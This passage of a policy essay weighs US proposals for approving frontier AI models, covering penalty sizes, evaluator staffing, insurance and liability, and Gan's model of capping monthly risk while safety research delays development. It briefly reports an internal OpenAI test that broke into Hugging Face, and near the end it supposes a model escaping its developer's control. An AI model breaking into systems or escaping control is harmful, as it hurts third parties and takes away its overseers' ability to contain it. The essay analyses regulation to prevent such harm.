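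The original FRONTIER Act, from July, placed its heaviest duties on companies with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts their number at roughly five. Each would have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment. The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A summary of that version by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors, gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's daily spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so a company in a close race might choose to pay the penalty.

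State laws don't yet hold up releases for testing. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, but developers don't need the state's approval. Tam notes in *United States* that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and annual audits in Illinois begin in 2028. In September, California's governor asked experts to consider requiring verifiers to work inside the companies, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

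### Whether public bodies have the staff

Suppose five companies each produce 12 models a year that need testing, including versions for internal use. If six people each spend 20 working days per model on each of Amodei's four dangers, testing all the models would take 28,800 working days a year, or the work of about 130 full-time evaluators. These assumptions are rough, and a model that needed new tests would take longer.

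The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general models, had more than 125 staff, including lawyers and policy specialists. CAISI was much smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, enough for perhaps 40 people at $250,000 each. All three may have grown since.

Only the British institute was close to the size this calculation calls for, and it also does research and has no power to approve releases. CAISI would have needed to be several times larger to do the testing in the SAFE AI Act. The 18-month wait would give CAISI time to recruit, but developers could carry on as before during it.

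The other two bills rely on private organisations, which would compete for the same experts. One argument for this approach is that hiring more government testers wouldn't be enough "because the tests don't exist yet", as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* puts it. Licensed organisations would have a commercial reason to invent better tests, but also a reason to favour tests their customers could pass.

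### Customers, insurers and courts

A licence may be unnecessary if companies lose enough money from unsafe products, as customers leave, insurers raise their prices and injured people sue. Developers would then wait for safety work because waiting would be more profitable than releasing an unsafe product.

Customers can see whether a model does its job, but they have little reason to notice harm to somebody else. Hugging Face, for example, was harmed by an internal OpenAI test, not by a product it had bought. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors, so it evidently doesn't expect customers to reward every measure.

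Scarce staff may have more influence than customers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei describing asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after hearing about it a few times. This is Amodei's own account, and a company can adopt a popular practice without letting it delay a release.

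Insurers have forced companies to take precautions before, as they did with some steam boilers. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to estimate the risk. Nobody has comparable records for catastrophes caused by frontier models, and an insurer that can't price the risk may refuse to cover it.

California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, and OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside evaluators the same week, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit probably didn't cause the agreements. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising them, and OpenAI cited the White House accord. Fear of lawsuits may still have played some part.

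A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion has an expected loss of at most $10 billion, so it has too little reason to wait. Liability works better for smaller and more frequent harms. The SAFE AI Act would combine testing with developer liability for unintended actions their models take against others.

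### A cap on monthly risk, with a deadline

Gan calculates how a shortage of effective safety research would affect the schedule if the government made developers wait by capping the risk they may impose each month. The model allows each stage of development to come at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival might overtake a developer that waited too long.

The monthly hazard is

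[h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

where F and S are again capability and safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and k(F) · dF/dt is the danger of moving to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion.

The minimum time follows in five steps:

1. Without safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The cap is 0.0492, so the hazard is 57 times too high.
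2. Reducing it 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 is about 57.
3. With the usual 5% of compute, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. With all the compute, learning is 2.74 times as fast, and each halving takes 2.9 months.
4. Before rounding, 5.8 halvings at 2.9 months each take 17.2 months.
5. Full-speed development takes 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more. Safety research can therefore be less productive than assumed, but not below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

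If a regulator can't rule out a productivity below 0.57, it can't promise to keep both the cap and the deadline. Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the final model. Gan finds a plan that works at 0.69, in which the developer spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path. Compute quadruples during that year, so the same development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

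The next table shows how long the delay becomes in Gan's simulation if the cap stays in place and the deadline doesn't.

| Productivity, relative to the fitted value | Minimum months of safety research | Delay in the simulation, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 34.4 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 68.7 | 52 |

If a lack of good tests or experienced researchers kept productivity at a quarter of the fitted value, that shortage would delay AI development by more than four years under an enforced cap.

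The 18 months, the 12-month deadline and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed are all judgements by the AI Futures Project. The fitted productivity also comes from a judgement, that a system of outside risk assessments, which Gan represents as a year's pause, would cut the 75% to 40%. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%. Gan notes that a lower risk leaves the 0.57 unchanged if the regulator lowers the cap in proportion. But if the full-speed risk were 5% and the cap stayed where it was, the final model would need only about one halving, or roughly three months of research.

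Safety learning in the model also depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. A developer learns no more from spending 5% of a million chips on safety than from spending 5% of a thousand. This assumption resembles premise 2. If learning also rose with the square root of total compute, the 17.2 months would fall to about 12 and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.21. Gan tests some alternatives in which compute makes safety research more productive, but nobody has measured the relationship.

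Slowing AI development can be harmful if safety research achieves nothing, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In that case, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule that makes researchers use a 21-month-old model raises it by 16.8 points. Amodei's proposed wait of two or three months is much shorter, but researchers would still need to do useful safety work during it.

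### Approval as a needless brake

An approval system can also delay safe models. If 20 models each wait 40 days and only one is dangerous, 19 of the delays prevent no harm. Amodei worries about this in medicine, where he expects AI to produce more drug candidates than regulators can handle. He wants stricter rules for AI because he thinks the risks are worse, but an AI regulator could also run short of reviewers.

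Approval may also protect established companies from competitors that can't afford it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has warned of such "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure slowing AI is worthwhile. They want any rule to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid putting careful developers at a disadvantage.

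Most of these problems come from how governments design and fund approval. Congress could charge developers fees and hire reviewers before a queue forms, rather than afterwards, as it did with medicines. Limiting the heaviest duties to about five companies would spare smaller ones. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models improve.

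A government would still have to decide what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline. If the model were approved automatically, the limit would again go unenforced, and a shortage of reviewers would lead to less testing. If the model had to wait, its developer would be delayed because the government hadn't hired enough reviewers. The regulator could instead let the developer release the model to a few vetted customers, which is how Anthropic released Mythos. Restricting release would help less if the model might escape its developer's control, because it could do harm before any customer had used it.
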